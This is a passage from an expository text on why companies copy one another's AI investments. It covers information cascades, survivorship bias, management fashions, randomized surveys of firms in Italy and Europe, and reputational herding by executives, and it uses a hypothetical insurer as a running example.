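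Even a small cost of evaluation makes matters worse. Once Ashby has bought, an unfavourable evaluation would only bring Brock back to even odds, so Brock can do no better by paying for one than by copying Ashby. If every later insurer reasons the same way, the industry relies on Ashby's evaluation alone and is wrong a third of the time, although the insurers that copied have saved the cost of checking. A serious evaluation of business software takes staff and months, so Marlow's position is probably closer to this version than to the one with free evaluations.

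Copying also depends on when companies choose to decide. In a model by Zhang, some companies have better information than others, but each company alone knows how good its own is. All of them wait, the best-informed company waits least, and the others copy it as soon as it moves. From outside, this would look like sudden confidence across the industry, but it would rest on one company's judgement.

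### How people behave in practice

Laboratory experiments partly support the theory. Bikhchandani and colleagues report that Anderson and Holt's 1997 experiments found cascades, along with departures from rational behaviour. Many later studies found that people rely on their own information more than they should, which can break cascades and benefits everyone who decides later. If the first ten insurers all overrated their own evaluations and followed them, the eleventh could work out what all ten had found. Market experience doesn't guarantee independence, though. In an experiment by Alevy, Haigh and List, professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade tended to follow other people's incorrect choices over their own information.

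Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. In the United States, each available kidney is offered in turn to patients waiting for a transplant. Zhang found that patients treated earlier refusals as a sign of poor quality and refused as well, so usable kidneys went to waste during a severe shortage.

Cascades are more dangerous when people forget that earlier adopters were themselves copying and count each adoption as separate evidence. If Marlow made this mistake after seeing ten insurers buy, it would be 99.9% confident that the assistant works (odds of 1,024 to 1), when it should be 80% confident. The review describes models in which this mistake makes people increasingly certain of a false belief as the number of adopters grows. One weak report will not end a cascade of that kind. How easily a real wave of adoption ends therefore depends on whether executives remember how little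 the later purchases prove, and it seems optimistic to assume that they usually do.

### Learning from the survivors

Companies can also copy one another into bad investments without working out any probabilities. They often look for a successful company and ask what it did. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, explains that this misleads them because failed companies are no longer there to study, and books and the business press concentrate on successful ones.

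In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, half bet heavily on a single technology and half spread their money over small trials. Of the heavy bettors, 50 gain 40% and 50 lose 40% and close. Of the cautious companies, 50 gain 5%, 50 lose 5%, and all survive. Both strategies return nothing on average. But anyone who looks only at the survivors will see that the heavy bettors gained 40%, making them the 50 best performers, while the cautious companies broke even on average.

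Denrell concludes that the available evidence will make concentrated spending look better than diversified spending, and uninformed practices look better than informed ones. For example, a company that commits everything at once and gets lucky becomes a case study, but magazines don't write about one that saves money by stopping after a pilot. Denrell told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) that people also call the same decision "visionary management" if it turns out well and "reckless behavior" if it doesn't.

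Pooling evidence would prevent most wrong cascades, but it doesn't help here if the evidence comes only from survivors. Marlow could read 100 accounts of successful AI projects and learn no more than it would from five, because it needs to know how many similar projects failed. Even companies that are doing well create the same bias if they publicise their good projects and quietly close the others. *Moonshots, Investment Booms, and Selection Bias*, a later study, also models companies that see failures less often than successes and don't account for this.

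### Waves of imitation

*In search of excellence* (Strang and Macy, 2001) describes a computer simulation of companies that imitate their most successful peers when they think they are failing. This rule was enough to produce waves of adoption, even when the innovation was worthless.

Suppose luck alone determines the results of 100 insurers, and ten of them use a worthless tool. There is a 10% chance that the year's best performer uses it. If it does, and 30 disappointed insurers copy that company, 40 insurers will use the tool, and the chance that next year's best performer is among them rises to 40%. The more popular the tool is, the more likely it is to feature in a success story. But it still does nothing for its users, so many of them are soon disappointed too. When a company that uses something else performs best, they copy that instead.

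This explains why companies move on without any news about the technology, which the basic cascade does not. Companies in a cascade keep making the same choice until new evidence arrives, whereas in the simulation ordinary bad luck is enough to send a company looking for the next idea. Strang, David and Akhlaghpour later added consultants, who also copy their most successful peers, in *Coevolution in Management Fashion*. Such simulations show that imitation could produce fads without anyone planning them, but not how many real fads started that way.

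Copying the leader can also be useful. In another simulation, Fang and Denrell (2021), in *Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress*, found that its usefulness depends largely on whether the leader keeps changing. If companies start out about equally good, first place tends to pass from one to another and imitators come across a variety of practices, but if one company stays ahead for years, everyone copies the same ones. By this reasoning, imitation is most likely to narrow an industry's choices when most of the industry's success stories are about one admired company.

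### Copying, or the same good news?

When many companies adopt a technology at about the same time, they may not be copying one another. They may all have read the same convincing trial, or the price may have fallen far enough to make the purchase worthwhile for all of them. Economists have known for decades that a group's average behaviour may not reveal whether its members influenced one another. Knowing who adopted first helps, since later adopters can't have influenced earlier ones, but it doesn't prove that the later ones copied. One company may have bought in March and another in June because the seller called on them in that order.

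Differences between places can be more informative. Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss tonsillectomy, which doctors once performed on millions of children without support from controlled studies. In 1938, some regions of England had half the national rate of the operation and others had three times the rate. The only explanation anyone could find was differing medical opinion. If doctors everywhere had been following the same good evidence, the rates should have been closer together. For AI, one could compare groups of insurers that had the same published evidence and prices but could see different competitors. If each group follows its own early movers, copying is the better explanation.

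Companies' reactions to news can also help show whether they are copying one another. A cascade among rational companies should end after a modest unfavourable report, whereas adoption based on a large body of shared evidence should hardly change. But this test can miss copying by companies that mistake every purchase for independent evidence, since they would also ignore the report.

The most direct test would use the companies' own evaluations of the technology. If shared good news explains the wave of adoption, most buyers should have favourable evaluations, and late buyers should have them about as often as early ones. If it is a cascade, many late buyers should have unfavourable evaluations or none at all. Researchers rarely see these evaluations, but a chief executive could check the company's own and ask competitors' staff whether they tested the product before buying it.

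Denrell has warned that studying only practices that spread widely can produce spurious findings. Whenever a practice becomes popular, some companies adopt it after others have, whatever the cause, so a fair test of copying would also have to include technologies that a few respected companies bought and almost nobody else did.

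## Do companies invest in AI because their competitors do?

Companies that expect their competitors to use AI are more likely to plan on using it themselves, but that does not prove they are copying. An executive who has already decided to buy AI may assume that similar companies think the same way. An executive who follows the technology closely is more likely both to buy it and to know who else has. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which they tell randomly chosen companies what their competitors are doing, then compare those companies' plans with the plans of companies that weren't told. If the plans differ by more than chance would explain, the information must have caused the difference.

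In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) report an experiment in Italy in which they told some companies how many of their competitors had adopted AI or robots. Among companies that received no information, those that expected more competitors to adopt AI or robots were more likely to plan on adopting either technology. But among companies that received the information, only plans to adopt robots rose significantly. An ordinary survey would have suggested that competitors' choices drove plans for both technologies.

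### How competitors can change what a technology is worth

In an information cascade, a company copies others because it infers something about the technology from their choices. Their choices may also change what the technology is worth. Economists call it *strategic complementarity* when a company gains more from investing if its competitors invest too.

Suppose Marlow Mutual is considering a large AI system that costs $3 million a year. Its annual profit, after paying for the system if it buys one, depends on what other insurers do:

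| | Other insurers don't buy | Other insurers buy |
|---|---|---|
| **Marlow doesn't buy** | $10m | $5m |
| **Marlow buys** | $9m | $6m |

If the other insurers don't buy the system, buying it lowers Marlow's profit by $1 million. If they do, they settle claims faster and take some of Marlow's customers, and Marlow then earns $1 million more with the system than without it. When every insurer faces the same figures, two outcomes are stable. Either nobody buys and each earns $10 million, or everybody buys and each earns $6 million. Which one happens depends on what the insurers expect one another to do.

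Marlow could therefore be right to follow its competitors in buying a technology that leaves the whole industry worse off. Its return would also depend on what its earnings are compared with. With the system, Marlow earns $1 million more than it would if only its competitors bought it, but $4 million less than it did before anyone bought it.

Competitors' adoption can also discourage a company from investing, because a later adopter may never recover its costs if early adopters cut their prices far enough. Theory alone isn't enough to predict whether news of competitors' adoption will raise or lower a company's investment.

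### The Italian experiment

Cullen and colleagues added questions to the Bank of Italy's 2025 survey of companies with at least 20 employees, and about 3,080 companies answered them. Each company first estimated what share of businesses of similar size in its sector were using AI, robots or both. The researchers then told a random half of the companies the actual share, calculated from the previous year's survey. This figure also counted businesses that had planned to start using them by the end of 2024, and it ranged from 13% among larger hotels and restaurants to 61% in one group of larger manufacturers.

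Most companies underestimated how common these technologies were. The half that received no figure guessed too low by an average of 24.6 percentage points, and 93% of them were at least 2.5 points too low. Every company then forecast its competitors' adoption by 2027 and described its own plans for that year.

| By 2027 | Without the information | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of competitors using AI or robots | 19.3% | +8.1 points |
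| Companies planning to use robots | 37.6% | +6.7 points |
| Companies planning to use predictive AI | 48.1% | +2.1 points (not significant) |
| Companies planning to use generative AI | 52.2% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

On average, companies that were told what share of their competitors used the technologies moved their own estimates about a quarter of the way toward the researchers' figure. These companies forecast that 27.4% of competitors would be using the technologies by 2027, although the figures they had received for current use averaged about 38%.

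Competitors may still influence companies' plans for AI, though an effect as large as the one on robots looks unlikely. The margins of error allow for an increase of up to 7.4 points in plans for predictive AI and 5.1 points for generative AI, compared with the 6.7-point effect on robots. But among the companies that had underestimated their competitors most, which the news should have surprised most, plans for robots rose by 11.2 points, while plans for predictive and generative AI rose by only 0.2 and 1.8 points.

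Cullen and colleagues also estimated how strongly companies react to a change in what they expect of their competitors, using only the changes in expectations that the information had caused. For every 10 points by which a company had underestimated its competitors, the information raised its forecast of their adoption by about 3.4 points and its own chance of planning to use robots by about 2.4 points. Dividing the second number by the first gives roughly 0.7 (the published estimate is 0.704). So when a company expects the share of adopters among its competitors to be one point higher, it becomes about 0.7 points more likely to plan on using robots itself.

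A reaction this strong could multiply the effect of any initial push. If a subsidy led 1% of companies to adopt AI, others would follow them, and more would follow those, until about 3.4% had adopted it, since 1 / (1 − 0.704) ≈ 3.4. But this calculation assumes that companies notice what their competitors do, and in the experiment they mostly didn't. The 0.704 estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.1, so the multiplier could be as low as 1.4 or have no upper limit.

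A flaw in the survey also affects the estimate. About 95% of companies could go back and change earlier answers, and some apparently corrected their first guess after reading the true figure. Informed companies' recorded guesses were suspiciously accurate, with a cluster at exactly the right answer. In face-to-face interviews, informed and uninformed companies' guesses looked alike.

The researchers dealt with this flaw by predicting each company's first guess from its characteristics, using a formula based on the uninformed half. The formula accounts for only 28% of the variation in guesses, but they argue that this imprecision would weaken the estimated effects and could not create them. The flaw doesn't affect the 24.6-point error, which comes from uninformed companies alone, or the 6.7-point rise in plans for robots, which doesn't depend on first guesses.

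### The European experiment

In *Innovation without Borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) repeated the Italian study's experiment for AI alone and added foreign competitors. Three of the Italian study's five researchers took part, so this is not a fully independent check. The experiment was part of a survey that the European Central Bank and the European Commission ran in late 2025, and the analysis covers 3,316 companies in 12 countries.

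Each company estimated what share of similar companies had invested in AI by June 2025, both in its own country and in Germany, France and Italy. The estimates were too low by an average of 14 percentage points for domestic companies and 7 for foreign ones. The researchers then told a random half of the companies the shares from an earlier round of the survey. They had calculated these shares separately for 96 combinations of country, sector and company size. The average combination contained 56 companies, but the smallest had only three, so some of the shares were rough.

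Every company then estimated what share of its total investment would go to AI over the next 12 months. The uninformed companies expected to spend 8.33% and the informed ones 10.13%. For a company that invests €1 million a year, the difference is €18,000. Companies that had overestimated their domestic peers tended to lower their plans, so the effect was not just general enthusiasm after a conversation about AI.

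Informed companies heard the domestic and foreign figures together, so Baumann and colleagues separated the effects by using differences in how wrong companies' initial estimates had been. For each additional percentage point in the share of domestic peers it expected to invest in AI, a company planned to devote another 0.570 percentage points of its own investment to AI. The corresponding estimate for foreign peers was −0.224, not significantly different from zero. Companies had believed the foreign figures, since they raised their forecasts of foreign investment, but they did not act on them.

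The 0.570 estimate can't be compared with the Italian 0.704, which concerns the chance of using a technology at all. The 0.570 also depends on the negative estimate for foreign peers, −0.224. The information raised forecasts of domestic peers' investment by 4.3 points and of foreign peers' investment by 3.3 points. The two estimates therefore imply that companies' own plans should rise by 4.3 × 0.570 − 3.3 × 0.224 ≈ 1.7 points, close to the 1.8 that the researchers observed. If foreign peers have no effect, the 1.8-point rise suggests a domestic effect nearer 0.42 (1.8 ÷ 4.3), which would still be substantial.

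### Why the results for AI differ

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different outcomes. Cullen and colleagues asked whether companies planned to use AI at all, while Baumann and colleagues asked what share of their investment would go to AI. When Baumann and colleagues looked only at whether companies planned any AI investment, they too found no significant effect. About three-quarters of uninformed companies already planned to invest something. News about competitors may therefore do more to raise AI spending among companies that already plan to invest than to get other companies to start.

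The information differed as well. Italian companies received a single figure for AI and robots combined, and a manufacturer could easily have read it as news about robots. A competitor's robots may also be more alarming than its AI. The median Italian company that used robots extensively devoted 15.5% of its investment to advanced technologies, compared with 4.0% for the median extensive user of AI. Most Italian companies with AI used it only experimentally or to a limited extent. Cullen and colleagues suggest that companies may be more cautious about following others that are still experimenting.

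The companies and dates also differed. The Italian survey ran between February and May 2025 and excluded companies with fewer than 20 employees, whereas more than half of the companies in the European sample had fewer than 15. Researchers could test which of these differences matters by giving some companies a figure for AI alone and others the combined figure, then asking both groups whether they planned to invest and how much.

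### Falling behind or learning?

A company might react to its competitors because it fears falling behind, or because their investment suggests that AI works better than it had thought. Baumann and colleagues call these the *competition channel* and the *learning channel*. In their model, a company's best level of investment is

(1 − a − b) × P + a × D + b × F

where P is its estimate of how productive the technology is in its country, D is the investment it expects from domestic companies, and F is the investment it expects from foreign ones. The weights a and b show how much other companies' investment adds to the value of its own. The competition channel works through D and F, and the learning channel through P. "Competition" is a slightly narrow name, because a and b can also reflect network effects, where one company's investment helps another.

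Suppose a is 0.5 and b is 0.1, and Marlow learns that domestic insurers will invest 10 units more than it had expected. It should invest 5 units more even if its opinion of AI hasn't changed. If the news also raises its estimate of AI's productivity by 5 units, it should invest another 2. An experimenter would see a rise of 7 but couldn't tell how much of it came from Marlow's higher estimate of AI's productivity.

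The response to foreign companies may be weak because they don't compete for the same customers. It may also be weak because they operate under different conditions, so their choices may reveal less about what AI could do for a company at home. The weak response therefore doesn't show whether companies are reacting to competition or learning from other companies' choices.

Both teams therefore looked at markets with different amounts of competition. A monopolist could learn from companies elsewhere but would have no competitor to fear, so the competition channel should be stronger where many companies share a market. The two studies point in opposite directions:

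| Reaction to expected adoption by domestic peers | Less concentrated markets | More concentrated markets |
|---|---|---|
| Cullen and colleagues (chance of planning to use robots) | 0.567 | 0.734 |
| Baumann and colleagues (share of investment going to AI) | 0.803 | 0.418 |

Neither difference is larger than its margin of error. Baumann and colleagues also found stronger reactions among smaller companies, companies that export less, and companies whose products are hard to trade across borders, all of which would fit the competition channel. But in each of these comparisons, the information changed expectations too little in one of the two groups to give a reliable estimate.

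The test is also questionable because strong reactions in concentrated markets could reflect rivalry as easily as learning. In a market with only two companies, which is highly concentrated, each has good reason to watch the other, as in the models of pre-emption. The existing data show that companies respond to one another, but don't show how much of that response is due to fear.

An experiment in Germany came closer to separating the two. *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024) describes the registered design, which had three groups of about 2,000 companies each. One group would receive no information, another would read about studies in which generative AI had raised productivity, and the last would learn how many companies in its own industry used AI. *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) reports that companies became more optimistic about AI's productivity, though no more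 certain of it, which supports the learning channel.

When companies that already used AI learned how common it was among their competitors, they cut their prices, as would be expected if they now saw more competition. Companies that had not yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their own business. Their optimism fits better with seeing an opportunity in competitors' adoption than with fearing being left behind. The price cuts suggest that some of the gains later adopters hope for may go to customers instead.

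Competition doesn't always frighten companies into investing. Cullen and colleagues cite an experiment by Abebe and others on management training in Ethiopia, in which companies did not feel threatened by competitors.

### From plans to purchases

The Italian and European experiments measured intentions, and respondents could say they planned to invest without committing to anything. Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Cullen and colleagues doubt this, because it is hard to see why people would exaggerate their plans for robots but not for AI. But even sincere plans can fail when costs rise, finance falls through or managers change their minds.

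Menkhoff followed companies for a year and found that some did act. When the person answering the survey had a lot of authority over decisions, companies that had become more optimistic about AI's productivity were more likely to have adopted it a year later. This makes sense, since those people could act on what they learned. But the result applies to only some of the companies, and it doesn't show whether adopting AI was profitable.

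Companies' plans to adopt AI can rise substantially without any news about competitors. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) reports an experiment that gave German employers information about automation. The share planning to adopt AI rose by 9.4 percentage points, from 71%, but the number of jobs they advertised over the next four months did not change. Hiring is an imperfect test of whether they acted on their plans, since a company can buy AI without changing its vacancies.

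US companies' forecasts of their own AI use have become more accurate. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported on a July 2026 paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared these forecasts with businesses' actual AI use six months later. Forecasts from the third quarter of 2023 implied that the proportion of businesses using AI would rise by more than 25%, but it rose by only 14%. Forecasts from the end of 2025 were much closer. More than 20% of businesses expected to be using AI six months later, and about 21% were. Many companies could still have changed their plans without affecting these totals, if about as many started using AI unexpectedly as failed to start. It is also unclear from the totals whether a plan that a company revised during a survey lasts as long as one its board has debated.

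### Do executives exaggerate the race?

In both experiments, most companies had underestimated how many of their competitors used AI, and accurate figures made them plan to invest more. This doesn't fit well with the popular account that companies invest from a fear of missing out, based on an exaggerated idea of what competitors are doing. If that were the reason, accurate figures should have made them less eager to invest.

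It doesn't rule that account out, though, because an executive can underestimate how many similar companies use AI and still exaggerate how much the leaders gain from it. Marlow's directors may worry about one large competitor that is constantly in the news and give little thought to the hundreds of insurers their own size. The surveys also counted very light use. Among the European companies, 32% used AI very infrequently, 29% moderately and 9% significantly. A respondent who left out occasional experiments when guessing how many other companies used AI would have given a low figure, even with a roughly accurate idea of how many used it seriously.

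The motives executives report depend heavily on how they are asked. Most of the CEOs in IBM's survey agreed that the risk of falling behind drives some of their early investments. Baumann and colleagues instead asked companies that used AI to choose their two main reasons from a list. The most common were improving core processes (28%) and improving other processes (25%), followed by supporting research and innovation (14%), reducing personnel costs (12%) and expanding the range of products (9%). The list did not include keeping up with competitors, yet companies in the same survey raised their planned spending when they learned about their competitors. A list of business reasons can therefore miss the influence of competitors, while asking directly about falling behind encourages people to agree.

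Both research teams suggest that governments could encourage investment by telling companies how many of their peers have adopted new technologies. This would help if companies are holding back because they wrongly think a profitable technology is rare. But if the early adopters were mistaken, it would spread their mistake faster. Cullen and colleagues also propose telling companies how productive new technologies are, which would better help them judge whether their peers were right.

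### Copying competitors' hiring

Companies can copy their competitors' hiring as well as their software purchases. *Herding Toward AI* (Godoy, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely companies matched their peers in building up staff with AI skills. Companies that followed their peers and also had strong absorptive capacity (the ability to take in and use outside knowledge) attracted about $630,000 more in capital investment.

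*AI skill herding and capital investment* (Masi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper by the same team that has not been peer reviewed, reports a less encouraging result for other companies. It found that copying competitors did not reliably help on its own. In its example, a company near a centre of AI expertise normally attracts $1 million a year from investors. If the company follows its peers, it attracts about $630,000 more if it has strong scientific and technical staff, but about $510,000 less if it lacks them. Unlike the experiments, this research did not assign companies to groups at random, so the companies that gained may have had other strengths that investors liked.

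The two papers also differ on what the companies were copying. Godoy and colleagues based their measure on the skills of existing employees. Masi and colleagues attribute the gain to job advertisements, and found no such benefit when they used employees' profiles to measure copying. If Masi and colleagues are right, a company could attract money by advertising for the same AI specialists as its competitors, whether or not it hired them.

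## What do executives gain from a fashionable technology?

An executive can gain from a purchase that loses the company money. If Marlow Mutual's AI system fails, Marlow bears the cost, but the chief executive who bought it may already have gained a reputation for being up to date, a larger bonus or a better job elsewhere. Refusing the system can also be riskier for the executive than for Marlow if every other insurer has bought one.

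### Why a shared mistake is safer

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy one another's investments and ignore important information of their own. Economists call this *reputational herding*. It happens because a mistake harms a manager's reputation less when other managers make it too.

Suppose the chief executives of two companies, Ashby and Marlow, decide in turn whether to buy an AI system that has an even chance of working. Half of all chief executives are able, but nobody, including the executives themselves, knows which half. An able executive's assessment of the system is right 80% of the time, and a less able executive's is no better than a coin toss. Able executives draw on the same good information, and in this extreme version two of them always reach the same assessment, even when it is wrong.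 The executives care only about their standing with the boards and recruiters who might hire them next. Those boards and recruiters see what each executive did and later learn whether the system worked.

Ashby buys, which reveals that its chief executive made a favourable assessment. Marlow's chief executive has made an unfavourable one. The two cancel out, so the odds are even again. If the labour market assumes that Marlow's executive acts on the assessment, it will revise its estimate of the chance that this executive is able, which started at 50%:

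| Marlow's executive | If the system works | If the system fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys, like Ashby | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Declines | 13% | 53% | 33% |

The 13% applies when Marlow's executive declines to buy and the system works. Because the two executives disagreed, they can't both be able. The chances that only Ashby's is able, that only Marlow's is, and that neither is are in the ratio 8 to 2 to 5, so the chance that Marlow's is able is 2 in 15. If both buy and the system fails, the labour market's estimate falls only to 46%, because the same information may have misled two able people.

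Marlow's executive is therefore better off buying. Prospective employers should eventually realise that anyone in this position would buy, and they will then learn nothing from the purchase. The executive's reputation therefore stays at 50%, which is still better than the average of 33% after an honest refusal. If Ashby had declined, the same reasoning would lead Marlow's executive to decline too, even after a favourable assessment.

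Scharfstein and Stein believed that the result depended on able managers making the same mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, the labour market's estimate of the chance that Marlow's executive was able would depend only on whether the decision was right, whatever Ashby had done. In this example, the estimate would be 62% after a right decision and 29% after a wrong one. If buying and declining were equally likely to be right, the estimate would average 45% either way, and the executive would have no reason to copy Ashby.

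A decade later, Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this tie occurs only when the odds are exactly even. Suppose everyone initially thinks the system is 55% likely to work. Ashby's favourable assessment and Marlow's unfavourable one still cancel out, leaving the odds at 55%. Buying is now more likely to be the right decision, so it gives Marlow's executive an average of 47%, compared with 43% for declining. The executive therefore copies Ashby, even though able executives' errors are unrelated.

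This can cost Marlow money. If the system earns $1 million when it works and loses $1.5 million when it fails, buying it at those odds loses Marlow an average of $125,000. In an information cascade, a company that copies others is at least making its own best decision. Here the executive's best decision differs from the company's, because the executive wants to be right as often as possible, regardless of how much each mistake costs.

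Sharing the blame still matters in some circumstances, such as when executives have some idea of their own ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that people who are confident enough in their ability follow their own assessment to stand out. In this example, a promising executive stops copying once they are about 55% sure they are able if able executives' errors are unrelated, or about 67% sure if able executives always make the same mistakes. Some less able executives may then contradict earlier decisions just to look able, so a public refusal to buy AI isn't proof of independent judgement either.

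The result also weakens if the system's value to one company is unrelated to its value to others. If its value to Marlow depends entirely on the state of Marlow's files and the skills of its staff, Ashby's purchase is no evidence of whether Marlow should buy. Executives would then copy one another for the sake of reputation only if able executives' assessments were related for some other reason. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that assumption hard to justify for unrelated decisions. By this reasoning, executives are more likely to copy one another on a general question, such as whether AI will matter in insurance, than on whether to automate a particular form.

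Executives rarely disclose the assessments they ignored, so researchers have looked for reputational herding among stock analysts, whose forecasts are public. Yan (2025), in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, compared analysts who won awards with runners-up of similar ability, before and after the awards. An award raises an analyst's reputation without improving the analyst's forecasting ability. In Yan's model, people with high reputations herd less because they trust their own information more and can survive a bad outcome. The model also predicts more herding when experts have closely related information, which helps separate concern for reputation from ordinary learning. The results were broadly consistent with the model.

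A chief executive may make one large AI investment whose results remain in dispute for years, unlike an analyst, who makes many forecasts that others can soon check. Still, the comparison between winners and runners-up suggests that celebrated chief executives may be freer to resist a wave of adoption than newly appointed ones, who have more reason to do what everyone else is doing.

### Looking like a well-run company

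Reputational herding assumes that employers eventually learn whether the technology worked. Often they can't tell, and then the decision to adopt may itself serve as evidence of good management. Sociologists use the term *legitimacy* for the approval a company earns by doing what outsiders regard as proper and modern. *What Bandwagons Bring* (Staw and Epstein, 2000) sets out this theory and then tests it.

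The theory goes back to Meyer and Rowan, who argued in 1977 that an organisation can show it is acting properly by adopting the programmes its society expects, whether or not these make it more efficient. For example, a hospital might set up a quality committee because regulators and patients expect one. In 1983 DiMaggio and Powell explained how such expectations make organisations in the same field more alike. Laws and powerful customers force some practices on them, professional training spreads others, and organisations that don't know what works imitate those that seem successful.

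Imitation under uncertainty looks much the same whether a company wants approval or just a cheap way to find a solution. To tell these motives apart, researchers need to measure whether imitation wins approval. Staw and Epstein describe two attempts from the 1990s. Deephouse found that Minnesota banks with conventional portfolios had more approval from regulators and the press. Westphal, Gulati and Shortell found that American hospitals that used quality management in the same way as other hospitals received higher ratings from their national accreditation body.

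However, banks and hospitals have little choice but to please their regulators, and Marlow's regulator can also insist on certain practices. No regulator requires a manufacturer to organise its staff into teams, so Staw and Epstein looked at large industrial companies, which could ignore a fashion without risking their licences.

### More admired, but no more profitable

Staw and Epstein studied 100 of the largest US industrial companies, across 25 industries, in the early 1990s. They chose three management ideas that were popular at the time: quality programmes, work teams and employee empowerment. To measure how closely the public associated each company with these ideas, they counted newspaper and magazine articles that mentioned both, and adjusted the count for the company's size. They also calculated these articles' share of the company's press coverage, which averaged about 2%.

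Press coverage doesn't show whether a company really used a technique, so Staw and Epstein added a third measure, based on the work of two other researchers. Easton and Jarrell had interviewed managers at companies with a reputation for *total quality management*, a programme for improving quality throughout an organisation, and rejected nearly a third of the companies because their efforts were inadequate. Of the 100 companies in Staw and Epstein's sample, 36 had passed Easton and Jarrell's screening.

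None of the measures predicted lasting improvement in profitability, which Staw and Epstein calculated from returns on sales, assets and equity. Companies with a larger share of their 1994 press coverage devoted to the fashionable techniques performed slightly worse in 1995. Each extra percentage point was associated with performance about a sixth of a standard deviation lower (the standard deviation measures how much companies typically differ). Press coverage had no significant association with performance over three, four or five years.

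The companies that had carried out total quality management did not improve significantly more than the others either, but the estimate is imprecise and doesn't rule out a worthwhile gain of about half a standard deviation. Profit across a whole corporation is also a crude test of a programme that may have reduced defects in some factories. And if most competitors improve their quality at the same time, customers may get better products without any one company earning more. The results therefore show only that large companies associated with the techniques were not visibly more profitable, not that the techniques were useless.

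Companies that had carried out total quality management still improved their reputations. *Fortune* magazine bases its annual list of most admired companies on ratings by executives and financial analysts, who score companies in their own industries. Between 1991 and 1995, these companies gained 0.35 points more than others with similar earlier reputations, performance and size (95% confidence interval about 0.1 to 0.6). The difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, since scores in the sample averaged 6.67 with a standard deviation of 0.88.

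Press coverage of the techniques had a separate effect. A company one standard deviation above average in coverage in 1992 scored about 0.15 points higher in 1995 than expected from its earlier reputation and performance. The same difference in 1994 profitability added about 0.13 points in that calculation. In calculations that started from 1990 or 1991, profitability mattered more than coverage.

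The raters gave companies associated with the techniques higher marks for innovation and quality of management, but not for financial soundness, use of assets or long-term investment value. Analysts and executives reacted in much the same way, although one might have expected executives from the same industry to be harder to impress, since they share suppliers and customers with the companies they were rating.

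Boards also gave larger salaries and bonuses to chief executives whose companies were associated with the techniques. Staw and Epstein found this after allowing for company size, performance, the chief executive's years in the job and the make-up of the board. In the comparisons over three, four and five years, they also allowed for earlier pay. But the association was modest. Before any adjustment, salary and bonus had a correlation of 0.15 with press coverage, compared with 0.47 with company size.

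Staw and Epstein found that the link between coverage and chief executives' pay barely changed when they took corporate reputation into account. Boards may have treated the techniques as direct evidence of a modern executive, rather than rewarding a better reputation. The link did not extend to long-term pay, such as stock options, which boards generally tie to results. It appeared in the part of pay that leaves most to the board's judgement, as we would expect if a fashion impresses a board without improving results.

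Fashion can't protect a company's reputation indefinitely. IBM topped *Fortune*'s list of most admired companies from 1983 to 1986, fell to 354th on the 1994 list after two years of losses, and rose to 37th in 1999 after its results recovered. An executive who adopts a fashionable technology gains some time, and perhaps a good bonus, before poor results damage the company's reputation.

### Fashionable information technology

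Wang (2010), in *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology*, asked whether technologies that companies buy bring rewards similar to those from ways of organising people, such as work teams and quality programmes. He studied 109 large American companies that appeared on the Fortune 500 lists between 1994 and 2003 and had reported their planned investments in a yearly survey. The study covered eight technologies: application service providers (companies that rent out software over a network), business process reengineering, customer relationship management, data warehouses, e-commerce, enterprise resource planning, groupware and knowledge management.

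Companies gained reputation when the press mentioned them alongside a technology growing in popularity, even if they had not invested in it. A 1% increase in such mentions was associated with a 0.52% higher score on *Fortune*'s list the next year. Each $1 million invested was associated with a score 0.66 points higher on the ten-point scale.

Neither number can hold for large changes. Wang's 0.66 points is three-quarters of the standard deviation in Staw and Epstein's earlier sample, for a sum that is trivial to a Fortune 500 company. At that rate, an average company in that sample could have passed the top of the scale by spending $6 million. If the 0.52% figure held for large increases, a company that doubled its mentions could have gone from 6.67 to about 9.6. Either the gains shrink quickly or the estimates should be interpreted more narrowly than they are in a short magazine article.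 The direction of the effect matches the earlier study and is easier to believe than its size.

Chief executives' pay followed the same pattern. A 1% increase in mentions was associated with about 0.27% more salary and bonus the next year, and $1 million of investment with about $45,000 more, regardless of how the company performed. At that rate, $6 million of investment would be associated with $270,000 more, which is about 12% of the average salary and bonus in Staw and Epstein's sample and within the range boards might pay.

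The two studies differ on performance. Companies that the press merely mentioned alongside a fashionable technology performed no better or worse afterwards. Companies that invested more than their peers saw the dip and recovery that Moser described, with higher returns by the third year. Wang suggests that the technologies disrupted work at first and then became part of it, whereas many companies dropped quality circles and total quality management once the fashion passed.

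The chief executive's reputation and pay, though, rose in the first year, while the company's returns were falling. An executive who collected a larger bonus and moved to another company after two years would have gained from the investment without having to show that it worked.

Companies that adopted technologies after press coverage of them had peaked did not improve their reputations by doing so. An executive who waits for proof may therefore miss the boost to reputation. This gives executives a reason to buy before the returns are known, apart from any advantage the company might gain over its rivals.

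### Do fashions bring admiration, or does admiration bring fashions?

In both studies, the companies chose for themselves what to adopt, so cause and effect could be reversed. Journalists may write about the management methods of already successful companies. Rich companies can also better afford new technology, and they tend to pay their executives more.

Staw and Epstein found that coverage did not go with high profits, which is evidence against the simplest version of this objection, that journalists picked successful companies and credited their techniques. They also used coverage from several years earlier and compared companies with similar starting reputations. In Wang's study, companies did not gain as much from technologies that were going out of fashion, as they should have if the gains came from already being admired and having money to spare.

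These checks can't rule out a common cause that changes over time. Suppose a board hires an energetic new chief executive at a high salary. She gives interviews, launches a quality programme and visits analysts, and within three years the company's reputation has risen. The programme may have contributed nothing, but no one could tell that from the company's earlier reputation and performance.

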